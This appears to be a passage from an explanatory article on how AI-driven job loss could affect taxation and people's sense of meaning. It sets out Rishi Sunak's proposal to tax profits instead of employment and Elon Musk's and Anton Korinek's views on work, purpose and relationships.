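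Sunak argued in The Times that an employer pays National Insurance on a new worker but no equivalent on AI, according to City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring*. He wants to scrap National Insurance and tax company profits instead, as Eastern Eye's *AI is already squeezing jobs for young workers, warns Rishi Sunak* reported. This would make people cheaper to employ and so might slow their replacement. If Musk's forecast came true, the change would not save their jobs, but it would have one large advantage over the present system, because the government could still tax profits when nobody earned wages.

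### Would people find meaning without work?

Musk and Sunak were closer on this question than the headlines about a clash implied. Musk acknowledged in 2023 that people might struggle for meaning without a career, although he thought the change was "probably a good thing" because so many jobs are dangerous or tedious. He joked that when he was working at three in the morning, he sometimes wondered why he didn't wait for the AI to do it. He kept working even though he was the richest man in the world, which supports Sunak's view that people get more than money from a job and Musk's view that some would keep working if they didn't have to.

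In 2025 Musk began comparing work to growing vegetables, which some people do for pleasure even though buying them is easier. The comparison suits people who already have an interesting occupation and can afford to buy their vegetables. It is less clear how it applies to someone whose job was mainly a reason to leave the house and see other people. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, raised this problem in Fortune, citing a Harvard study, begun in 1938, that found people get satisfaction from meaningful relationships. He said most of these relationships now come from work. A society without jobs would need another way for people to form them.

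We can't learn much about how that would go from present-day unemployment, because people who lose their jobs now usually lose income and standing as well. Retired people with good pensions are a closer comparison, and many of them are content. But they stopped after a working life, when their friends were stopping too, and a twenty-year-old who had never been needed for anything would be in a different position.

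Musk has grown less sure of the answer. According to another Fortune report (2026), he warned in January 2026 that a universal high income could bring social unrest and a deeper crisis of meaning, and asked whether people who got everything they wanted would really want that future.
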